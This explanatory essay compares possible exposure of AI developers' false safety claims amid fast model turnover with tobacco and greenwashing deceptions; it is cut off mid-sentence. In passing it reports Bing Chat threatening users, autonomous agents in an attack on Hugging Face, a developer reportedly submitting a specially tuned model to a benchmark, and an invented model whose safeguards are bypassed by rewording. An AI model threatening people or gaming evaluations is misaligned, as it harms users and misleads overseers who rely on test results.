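# Rapid AI model turnover and the slow exposure of tobacco and greenwashing deception

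## Safety claims, independent checks and the question of timing

A safety claim is an AI developer's public statement about how safe its models, safeguards or conduct are, or will be. An independent check is a test or investigation of such a claim by someone the developer does not control. Checks take time, and AI products change while they are under way. Cigarette makers sold much the same product from their public reassurances of 1954 to the legal settlement of 1998, more than four decades later. An AI company may replace a model within months of making a claim about it, and withdraw it altogether after about a year. It is unclear whether this speed protects companies that make false claims or exposes them sooner.

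Most of the claims at issue concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One such model can draft a contract, write a computer program and answer a medical question. Frontier models are the top tier of foundation models, which, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then power many applications. No model stays at the frontier for long. A model is superseded when its developer releases a successor, though customers may keep using the older one. It is retired when its developer stops making it available, after which outsiders cannot test it.

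### Where developers make safety claims

Developers usually make safety claims in a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests and usually comes out with the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that advised the state, gathers several examples. In February 2025 Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude 3.7 that its next model might well need stricter safeguards, of the kind it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In May it added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in April 2025 that its o3 and o4-mini models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. These statements read more like warnings than boasts, but each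 also contains a reassurance that an outsider would want to check, either that the model has not yet reached the dangerous level of capability or that its safeguards will work.

Other claims are less tied to a launch. In risk reports, developers assess the dangers of their models, sometimes several at once, and the measures they have taken against them. In safety policies, they set capability thresholds and promise to act if a model passes them. They also make public pledges. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that it broke a pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power, and objecting to the age rating it claimed for its app, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Such claims can appear anywhere a company speaks to the public. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation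 Risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, lists securities filings, earnings calls, investor presentations, websites and marketing. Cooley argues that new state laws require developers to file far more about their models, and that regulators and investors can compare every filing with the advertising.

Safety-washing is misleading people into thinking that an AI product or company is safer than it is. The term is modelled on greenwashing, which is misleading people into thinking that a product or company does less harm to the environment than it does. *Safety Washing*, a paper on testing language models, uses the term more broadly for any systematic overestimate of safety that arises from the tests themselves, so an honest developer can safety-wash without knowing it. Only the narrower sense bears on deterrence, because a company can hardly be deterred from misleading people if it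 does not know it is doing so.

### Who can check them

Testers the developer pays or invites usually see a model first, sometimes before its release, on terms the developer sets. Their independence depends on those terms, and a tester who needs the company's permission to publish has little of it. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company, have closer access to its systems and staff. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, also test some models before release, generally by agreement with the developer.

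Academics can test a model that is on sale without an invitation, but they see less of it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies restrict the data outsiders need, while their own research teams work with little external scrutiny and much larger budgets than even the best-funded university laboratories. The companies also give money to universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) examined computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, they could establish the funding of 33, of whom 19 had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. They could not determine the funding of another 16, and their sample covered only four elite universities. They do not accuse anyone of dishonesty, but they worry that funding shapes which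 questions people ask, with or without intent.

Ordinary users find faults too. After Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, in February 2023, users discovered that it sometimes turned hostile and threatened them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. The public therefore learned about the hostile behaviour but not the choices that had led to it. Journalists can sometimes uncover such choices. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) counts investigative reporting and independent audits among the best means of resisting industry influence. But it also cites an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which company representatives were by far the most frequently quoted sources and no civil society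 voice made the top 25.

Courts are slow, but unlike the other checks, they can order a company to hand over its documents. In October 2026, attorneys general from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with shared counsel and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. They cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about the autonomous AI agents involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. These are still allegations, and the suits have not yet brought out the companies' internal documents.

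### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they told the public that the science was unsettled, and oil companies kept internal projections of climate change. Critics of the AI industry see a similar gap between what developers know about their models and what they publish. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco and AI industries' funding of universities. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry facing regulation pays to create doubt and then calls for more evidence before anyone acts. They print three unattributed quotations, from a doctor's testimony on tobacco in 1965, a paper against climate action in 1990 and a letter against a Californian AI bill in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. Birhane and colleagues sorted the AI industry's influence on regulation into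 27 tactics, found 249 instances in 100 news articles, and judged that many of the tactics mirror those of tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil companies. By June 2026 the technology press was also making the tobacco comparison. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, applied it to a suit that Florida had just brought against OpenAI.

Most of these writers concede limits. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and draw no conclusion about whether the tactics changed any law. Abdalla and Abdalla call the analogy "polarizing and imperfect". They note that most people think large technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that an algorithm has damaged a society. They also could not prove intent, because historians know the tobacco companies' intentions only from documents that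 litigation forced the companies to release. The Californian group says it is not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. It observes that many AI companies have published safety frameworks, though it is too early to know whether they will follow them.

A more awkward difference is that tobacco companies played down the danger of their product, whereas several AI executives advertise it. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) grants this and offers a cynical reading, that leaders who stress the risks present themselves as the only people able to manage them. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies do nearly the reverse of what cigarette makers did, emphasizing possible future risks instead of doubt. Nonprofit groups that sued five AI developers in November 2026 have built their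 case on such statements. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, they cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

The comparison still holds, in an altered form. An AI company's false claim is more likely to be that it has a known danger under control, or that it will stop if control fails, than that its product is harmless. An afternoon with the model or one internal memo may be enough to prove such a claim false, without decades of medical statistics.

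### Three lengths of time

The harm a false claim does to the company that made it depends on how long the claim matters, how long it takes to check, and how long the public holds a failure against the company.

Customers rely on a model's system card while they are choosing or using that model, so most of the card's influence on sales ends when they move to the successor. A pledge about the company's conduct can continue to influence them after they switch.

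Delay should be measured in two ways. The checking lag is the time from a model's release to the publication of an independent check of it, whatever the checkers find. The exposure lag is the time from a false or broken claim to public proof that it was false or broken. A short checking lag does not guarantee a short exposure lag, because a prompt check can miss the fault or examine the wrong thing. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public benchmark, different from the one it released. Customers would have learned little about the released model from those scores, even if they had been published promptly.

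Whether a late exposure harms a company at all depends on the public's memory. Reputational deterrence is the restraint a company shows because it expects to lose customers, staff, investors or political goodwill if a false claim is exposed. It depends on the loss the company foresees when it drafts the claim, and the company can easily discount a loss that it expects to fall on a product it will no longer be selling.

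An invented case shows how the time needed to test a model interacts with the time it stays on sale. On 3 March 2025 a company named Larkfield releases a model, Lark 4, and states in the system card that its safeguards block 99 per cent of requests for help in attacking computer networks. A university team begins testing in April and by July has established that rewording a request gets past the safeguards one time in three. After review, the team publishes this result on 24 November, 38 weeks after the release. The result is correct and Larkfield's claim was false. But Larkfield puts Lark 5 on sale on 16 June, most customers switch by September, and the company retires Lark 4 on 3 November. The finding therefore comes too late to reduce sales of Lark 4, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Larkfield can also reply, perhaps truthfully, that the new model has better safeguards.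 Had the team published on 2 May, Lark 4 would have remained the company's newest product for another 45 days.

### Two hypotheses

Larkfield's case leaves open what the buyers of Lark 5 will make of the news, and there are two opposed views of it.

Under the escape hypothesis, turnover lets companies avoid exposure. Buyers choose among current models, so a fault in last year's model is no help to them. Every release comes with new claims that nobody has had time to check, so buyers are always relying on untested claims. A company that understands this has little to fear from overstating its safeguards. The state complaints against OpenAI contain a similar accusation, that the company has rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing.

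Under the repeated-test hypothesis, an AI company's deception is exposed sooner than a tobacco company's was, because each release is a new test of the same company. A cigarette company could defend one product for decades, against a disease that took decades to appear. An AI company must defend its safety claims again with each model, and users start testing the model on the day it is released. Suppose a company habitually overstates its safeguards, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of proving it on any given release. Their chance of catching it at least once in *n* releases is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67 per cent after five releases and 89 per cent after ten. Ten releases would take two and a half years at four a year.

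That arithmetic overstates the chance of exposure for two reasons. It treats the attempts as independent, but if outsiders fail because the company withholds access or because nobody pays for the work, they will probably fail for the same reason next time. It also assumes that the company makes false claims repeatedly, and a company that makes one false claim about one model runs the risk only once.

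The disagreement is about whether a finding about an old model is evidence only about that model or also about the company that made it. If it is only about the model, it matters less once the model is replaced, but if it is about the company, it also counts against the company's later claims. Attorneys general focus on the company. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT. ChatGPT keeps its name however often OpenAI changes the model it runs on. Customers may not hold old findings against the company in this way, particularly when the newest model is also the best one they can buy.

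## How the tobacco companies' deception was exposed

In a January 1954 advertisement, the American cigarette companies told the public that they did not believe their products damaged health. By January 1964, scientists had established that smoking kills. Internal documents leaked in 1994 and 1995 finally let outsiders prove that the companies had known this, so the deception itself stayed hidden for about forty years. It took longer to hold the companies legally responsible. They settled with most of the states in November 1998, nearly 45 years after the advertisement, without admitting liability, and a federal judge ruled in August 2006, after 52 years, that they had committed fraud.

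| Date | Event | Time since the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 1964 | The Surgeon General reports that smoking causes disease | 10 years |
| 7 May 1994 | *The New York Times* publishes Brown & Williamson's internal documents | 40 years 4 months |
| 1 July 1995 | A researcher posts the documents online | 41 years 6 months |
| March 1997 | Liggett settles with more than 20 states and agrees to release its documents | 43 years 2 months |
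| 26 January 1998 | Minnesota's trial begins | 44 years |
| November 1998 | Four companies sign the Master Settlement Agreement | 44 years 10 months |
| 17 August 2006 | A federal judge rules that the companies committed fraud | 52 years 7 months |
| November 2017 | Court-ordered corrective advertisements begin | 63 years 10 months |

### The evidence that smoking kills

Doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer long before the companies responded. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the link to a 1939 paper by the American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported that 96.5 per cent of lung-cancer patients were moderate to heavy smokers. Such figures could not rule out that smokers differed from other people in some other way that caused the cancer. In 1953 Wynder painted cigarette tar on the backs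 of mice, and the mice grew tumours. In its chronology of the tobacco litigation, the American public broadcaster PBS calls this study a landmark.

The companies replied on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954). It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. The companies wrote that eminent doctors had questioned the mouse experiments and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and promised to fund research into every aspect of smoking and health and to cooperate closely with public health officials.

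The advertisement therefore mixed a claim about science with claims about the companies' beliefs and future conduct. Medical research could refute the claim that there was no proof, but outsiders needed the companies' internal documents to establish what the executives believed or how they spent their research money.

In 1954 the companies' claim about the science was still arguable. Kessler (2006), the judge in the later fraud case *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. Health officials accepted the link sooner than the companies did. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts that Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957. The Royal College of Physicians in London published its report on smoking in 1962, and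 Burney's successor, Luther Terry, released the American report on 11 January 1964, ten years and a week after the Frank Statement. Kessler dated the scientific consensus to Terry's report. *Life* magazine headlined its article "Verdict on Cigarets: Guilty as Charged", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

The companies stood by their claim and suffered little for it. A 1965 law put a health warning on every cigarette packet, and Congress banned broadcast advertising for cigarettes in 1971. In 1972 Philip Morris's Marlboro became the best-selling cigarette brand in the world, soon after the company's chairman said on television that he did not accept that cigarettes were hazardous.

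### Forty years of lawsuits

Smokers and their families began suing as soon as the evidence appeared. Eva Cooper sued R.J. Reynolds in 1954 over her husband's death from lung cancer, and lost. According to the US health department's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, people had been filing such suits for ten years when Terry's report came out, and another thirty years passed before litigation had a deep effect on tobacco control.

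Suits against the companies often failed because plaintiffs could not prove what had caused a particular death. In 1985 the lawyer Melvin Belli took the case of Mark Galbraith, a three-pack-a-day smoker who had died at 69, to a California jury. It was the first case of its kind to reach a jury in fifteen years. Belli lost, 21 years after the Surgeon General's report, because he had not proved that smoking killed Galbraith or that Galbraith was addicted. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so company lawyers can suggest many other causes. Medical statistics covered smokers in general and could not establish what had killed one man.

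The companies also argued that smokers had always known the risks and had chosen to take them. This was hard to reconcile with their public position that nobody had proved there were any risks, but a company could win if the jury accepted either argument.

According to HHS, the tobacco companies deliberately made lawsuits far more expensive than necessary to deter plaintiffs, so only an extremely small percentage of people harmed by tobacco ever sued on their own.

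The few plaintiffs whose cases got further won little. Rose Cipollone sued in 1983 and died in 1984, and her family continued the case. In 1988 the court ordered the cigarette maker Liggett to pay them $400,000, and Judge Lee Sarokin ruled that there was evidence of an industry conspiracy. In 1990 the lawyer for Nathan Horton, a Mississippi smoker, won a case against American Tobacco, but the jury awarded no damages.

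### The leaked documents

Plaintiffs lacked proof of what the companies had privately concluded, and lawyers guarded much of that proof. Kessler found that the industry's lawyers, along with its executives, directed joint research and helped choose special research projects. In 1988 a Louisville law firm, Wyatt, Tarrant & Combs, hired Merrell Williams to analyse and organise the internal papers of its client Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker. The firm laid him off in 1992 and sued him the following summer, alleging that he had copied and taken confidential documents.

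In May 1994 Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer, carried the papers to Washington by hand and gave them to Henry Waxman, a congressman who was investigating the industry. *The New York Times* published them on 7 May. They were damaging partly because the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Waxman's committee only 23 days earlier, on 14 April, that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Yet Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, had written in a 1963 memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The memo had stayed private for about three decades.

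A few days after the newspaper published the papers, someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson sued Glantz and the university in February 1995 to get them back. On 1 July Glantz put them on the internet. The university's public archive of industry documents also holds papers from later cases. Its transcript of the Frank Statement, headed *Jan. 4, 1954*, has an exhibit number from Minnesota's suit.

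Former employees and journalists who tried to expose the companies faced legal threats. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's vice president for scientific research, had signed a confidentiality agreement in 1993. He agreed to talk to CBS, but the network feared a lawsuit and broadcast its report in November 1995 without his full interview. It showed the whole interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* published his testimony from Mississippi's suit online. ABC, which had reported that companies "spiked" their cigarettes with nicotine, apologised on air in 1995 and paid $15 million towards Philip Morris's legal fees.

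In August 1996 a jury in Jacksonville, Florida, awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, who had sued Brown & Williamson. One juror said that the company's released documents had influenced the decision. Within an hour of the verdict, Philip Morris's shares had lost $12 billion in value, even though it was not a defendant. Investors evidently thought that the evidence against one company could hurt the others.

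### The states' suits and the 1998 settlement

States, rather than smokers, brought the suits that finally forced the companies to pay. In May 1993, after visiting a woman with a smoking-related illness in a Memphis hospital, the Mississippi lawyer Mike Lewis had the idea that Mississippi could sue to recover what it had spent on treating smokers. Because a state had not chosen to smoke, the companies could not tell a jury that it had known the risks. A state could also afford a long case. Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, announced the suit on 23 May 1994, sixteen days after *The New York Times* published the documents. By the end of August 1997, at least forty states had sued.

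In March 1996 Liggett, the defendant in Cipollone's case, broke with the other tobacco companies and settled with five states and 67 law firms, the first agreement of its kind in forty years of litigation. A year later it settled with more than 20 states and agreed to hand over its internal documents. Until then the public had depended on papers taken from one company without permission.

Minnesota had filed its suit in August 1994, and the case uncovered still more documents. In December 1997 Thomas Bliley, a congressman from Virginia, subpoenaed papers that four companies had produced for the case, and the public could read them within the week. The trial began on 26 January 1998. Three days later tobacco executives told Congress that nicotine was addictive under current definitions of the word and that smoking might cause cancer.

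Meanwhile the industry was trying to settle every suit at once. In June 1997 the companies and the attorneys general announced a $368.5 billion deal, which needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's bill was tougher than the deal and gave the companies no protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998, and the bill failed.

The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 replaced a bill that had failed. According to Duke University Libraries' *Master Settlement Agreement, 1998*, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed it with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories, and it was the largest civil settlement in American history. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay billions of dollars in annual instalments, stop aiming advertisements at children,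 give up billboards, and dissolve the Tobacco Institute and the industry's research groups. They admitted no liability. The agreement was weaker than the failed bill, which, HHS notes, would have set aside $2.5 billion a year for preventing smoking and fined the companies if too few young people stopped.

The documents were first published forty years and four months after the Frank Statement, and the settlement followed four and a half years later. Secrecy therefore accounts for most of the delay. The leak was not the only reason the states won a settlement where earlier suits against the same companies over the same diseases had failed, because the states' lawyers also had a new legal theory. But without the documents, the states would have been arguing mainly about medicine, and the companies had been winning that argument since 1954.

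### What became of the Frank Statement's promises

Once the documents were public, a team of health researchers could compare the Frank Statement with the companies' later conduct. They collected public statements made by the companies and their joint bodies since 1954 and checked them against internal papers, many from a collection of 116 documents that lawyers for Connecticut had assembled for the state's suit. They also searched the companies' document websites and used opinion polls to find out what smokers had believed.

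The tobacco companies maintained until 1999 that nobody had proved smoking harmful, although their own scientists had concluded otherwise much earlier. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers in 1953 and judged that they tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A scientist from British American Tobacco toured laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported in 1958 that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. An internal Liggett memorandum of 1961 described materials in cigarette tobacco as "cancer causing", "cancer promoting" and "poisonous".

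The companies did not properly keep their promise to fund research either. They set up the research committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, but its first scientific chairman testified in 1960 that it had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In 1989 only one in six of the scientists it funded said that their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health. A search for 29 leading industry executives and scientists in a government database of more than 63,000 papers on smoking found fewer than 100 entries. A 1962 memo by Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, helps explain why there were so few. He wrote that the company had left much of its data unpublished because the data concerned substances that caused or promoted cancer, or material that it could patent.

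The tobacco industry claimed to cooperate with public health officials, but a 1972 memo by Fred Panzer, a Tobacco Institute vice president, described a different strategy. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

Despite the deception, consumers slowly learned that smoking causes lung cancer. In January 1954, 41 per cent of people polled by Gallup said smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by September 1999, 92 per cent did. They were less clear on the details. In a 1970 study sponsored by R.J. Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know. In 2001, nearly 60 per cent of smokers thought the companies still did not believe smoking could cause cancer.

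The researchers make a strong case that the companies broke their promises, since they quote the companies' own scientists. Their evidence on how typical those scientists were is less balanced, because Connecticut's lawyers collected the documents to win a case and had no reason to include papers that favoured the other side. The researchers also conclude that the broken promises left the public misinformed, but polls alone cannot establish this. Smokers had also seen decades of cigarette advertising, and many had their own reasons for not wanting to believe the worst about smoking.

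It is also uncertain when the lying began. An industry lawyer recalled that many executives in 1953 sincerely expected science to clear cigarettes, so the company heads who signed the Frank Statement may have believed it. But they or their successors kept repeating the claim after their scientists had rejected it. Even counting only from Liggett's 1961 memorandum, the public waited 33 years for the leak.

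### The racketeering ruling

The federal government was not a party to the settlement, and on 22 September 1999 the Justice Department sued the major manufacturers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress had written with organised crime in mind. The trial opened in September 2004. In passages reprinted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler described a seven-year case with millions of documents, more than 1,000 court orders and about nine months of testimony from 84 witnesses.

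Some evidence was lost during the litigation. According to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the court found in 2004 that eleven senior Philip Morris executives had broken its order to preserve documents. It fined the company $2.75 million and barred all eleven from testifying.

On 17 August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years, as quoted in the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *25-Year History of the Racketeering Lawsuit Against the Tobacco Industry* (2022). She found that they had misled the public about low-tar cigarettes and the health effects of smoking and second-hand smoke, manipulated nicotine, suppressed research and destroyed documents. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld almost all of her findings of liability in 2009, and the Supreme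 Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

In 1999, before her ruling, a Florida jury had already found in a class action on behalf of addicted smokers that the companies had committed fraud and conspired to hide the dangers of smoking. But the federal case covered the whole campaign, and its judgment survived every appeal.

The defeat still cost the companies little. The government had cut its demand to $14.5 billion at the end of the trial, and Kessler awarded nothing on that scale. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* explains that an appeals court had limited her to remedies against future fraud, so she could not make the companies pay for past fraud. Instead she ordered them to publish corrective statements and to keep the internal documents from their American health lawsuits public for another fifteen years.

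The companies fought over the wording of the corrective statements for a decade. In 2015 the appeals court ruled that they did not have to say they had deliberately deceived the public, according to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015). They did have to admit that they had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. The first corrective advertisements appeared in November 2017, eleven years after the 2006 ruling, and signs had to stay up in shops until the end of June 2025.

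### Why an old deception still counted

A finding about events in the 1950s could still hurt the companies in the 1990s because they were still selling cigarettes. All four companies in the Master Settlement Agreement had sponsored the Frank Statement. Someone who smoked their cigarettes in 1954 could well still be buying them forty years later because nicotine is addictive, and might have the disease that the companies had said nobody could prove smoking caused.

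The companies' continuity also mattered in law. Kessler could act only against future fraud, so the government had to persuade her that the companies were likely to deceive people again. The companies argued that the 1998 settlement had made this unlikely. In 2004 she ruled that the settlement did not by itself remove the danger, and the case went ahead. The companies would have had a much better argument if they had left the cigarette business.

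Cigarettes changed during those years, and the companies made false claims about the new versions too. As the cancer evidence spread in the 1950s and 1960s, the companies promoted filters and then low-tar brands, which worried smokers could switch to instead of quitting. But smokers compensated by puffing harder or smoking more, and the corrective statements now say that people take in essentially the same tar and nicotine from low-tar cigarettes as from regular ones. The old evidence still applied to the new cigarettes, because the smoke still caused cancer and the nicotine was still addictive.

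In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court broke up the class action that had produced the 1999 verdict, but it allowed members of the class to rely on the jury's findings in their own suits. They no longer had to prove that cigarettes were addictive or that the companies had conspired to hide information. About 8,000 people filed suits in 2007 and 2008. HHS reports that by the end of 2013 juries had decided 105 of these cases and found for the plaintiff in 71.

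## How long greenwashing has taken to expose

Of four well-known greenwashing cases, Exxon's took the longest to expose. The American oil company, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, publicly cast doubt on climate change for at least 18 years before journalists published its scientists' private warnings. Volkswagen spent about six years selling diesel cars rigged to pass emissions tests before it admitted doing so. Official findings against the German fund manager DWS and the French oil company TotalEnergies came less than five years after their misleading claims.

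| Company | Misleading claim | First contrary evidence | Public proof | Exposure lag | Official finding or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon | 1997: Lee Raymond questions whether the Earth is warming | 1977: scientists warn managers privately | 2015: journalists publish internal documents | 18 years | No court finding of greenwashing by October 2025 |
| Volkswagen | About 2009: sells diesels as meeting American emissions limits | 2014: university researchers analyse road tests | September 2015: company admits cheating | About 6 years | Notice of violation, September 2015 |
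| DWS | January 2019: posts its sustainability policy on its American website | Late 2020: internal check; August 2021: whistleblower goes public | September 2023: American regulator publishes its findings | 4 years 8 months | $19 million, September 2023; €25 million, April 2025 |
| TotalEnergies | May 2021: campaigns on its climate ambitions | March 2022: campaign groups sue | October 2025: Paris court rules | 4 years 5 months | Order to withdraw the claim and publish the ruling |

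Exxon's lag depends on the starting date. Its scientists first warned managers in 1977, 38 years before the public found out, which is close to the forty years that tobacco companies kept their secret. The earliest false public claim in the table's evidence dates from 1997, which gives a lag of 18 years. If Exxon began carrying out the strategy in its 1988 internal memo that year, the lag was 27 years.

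The shorter lags may also make investigators look faster than they are. A claim made in 2021 cannot yet have taken decades to expose, and nobody can measure the lag for greenwashing that is still secret. The four cases are better evidence of what speeds up or slows down exposure than of how long it usually takes.

### Exxon's private forecasts

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, showed the company's management committee a graph in which carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Exxon's scientists then developed climate models, mostly with academics. In 1982 a briefing on the greenhouse effect circulated widely among managers, marked for authorised company use only.

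In public, the company instead cast doubt on climate science. The 1988 memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 Raymond, by then ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still said in 2015 that climate models "simply are not that good".

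In 2015, journalists at InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had warned of dangerous warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) later examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. It found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with observed temperatures up to 2019. Ten were statistically consistent with the observed warming, and 12 were after adjusting for differences between the forecast and actual causes of warming, chiefly carbon dioxide.

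They also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 100 per cent means perfect agreement with the observed temperatures, and a score below zero means the projection did worse than assuming no change. Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent and 18 projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69 per cent, so Exxon's scientists knew about as much as others in the field.

Tillerson said publicly in 2015 that "we" did not really know how the climate effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon had privately projected in 1982 that the higher level would bring 1.3°C more warming. That projection had a skill score of 82 per cent, though it narrowly failed the test of consistency with observed temperatures.

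Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. They have given expert input in some lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil company shares. But they disclose this, and other researchers can repeat their calculations because the documents are in public archives, including one that ExxonMobil provides.

The science was never entirely secret. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, and in 1995 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said it had detected a human effect on global temperature. Outsiders could therefore dispute the company's doubts long before 2015, but, as with the tobacco companies, they needed the internal documents to prove that its managers had known better.

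When the proof was published, ExxonMobil was still selling fossil fuels and its chief executive was still criticising climate models, so the disputed claim was current. The company denied the accusation. In *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where Rahmstorf works, Supran calls the forecasts the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim that critics had accused it falsely.

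Cities, counties and states have filed dozens of lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies. Massachusetts, for example, accuses ExxonMobil of deceiving the public about what it knew. In 2022 the Philippines' human rights commission found that large fossil-fuel companies, including ExxonMobil, had deliberately obscured climate science, and said they might be liable for it. But Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) calls the October 2025 ruling against TotalEnergies the first in which a court held a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy. So ten years after the documents came out, ExxonMobil's opponents had not won such a ruling against it.

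### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Outsiders exposed Volkswagen much faster because they could measure what came out of its cars. From model year 2009, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

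Repeating the official test would never have revealed the cheating, because the software was designed to pass it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three European diesels, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, both on the road and in the laboratory. The results were puzzling enough that the EPA and California's air regulator investigated. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records that Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September.

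DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates the university's analysis to 2014. Volkswagen's cars had therefore been on sale for about five years before outsiders had evidence against them, and the company admitted the cheating less than two years later. The EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests to look for software like Volkswagen's, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

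The notice covered model years up to 2015, and the EPA's longer list of affected vehicles included 2016 Audis, so Volkswagen could not dismiss this as a problem with discontinued cars. The researchers had measured excess emissions from older cars and from newer ones that cleaned their exhaust differently. Volkswagen had kept cheating after replacing the technology, so a fault in the old cars was evidence about the new ones.

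The older cars were also still on the road, and anyone who could borrow one could test it, which is impossible with a retired AI model.

### DWS's sustainable funds

Outsiders could not see whether DWS's analysts chose investments the way the company claimed. In August 2018 DWS, which is majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, wrote a policy requiring its investment staff to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, such as a company's carbon emissions or treatment of workers. It posted the policy on its American website in January 2019. That December its American subsidiary paid an investment magazine to publish an interview with a senior DWS executive, headed "When ESG is in your DNA". The executive said that every investment team used the company's ESG rating tool to make decisions. DWS's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the magazine printed "every", and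 the company did not notice.

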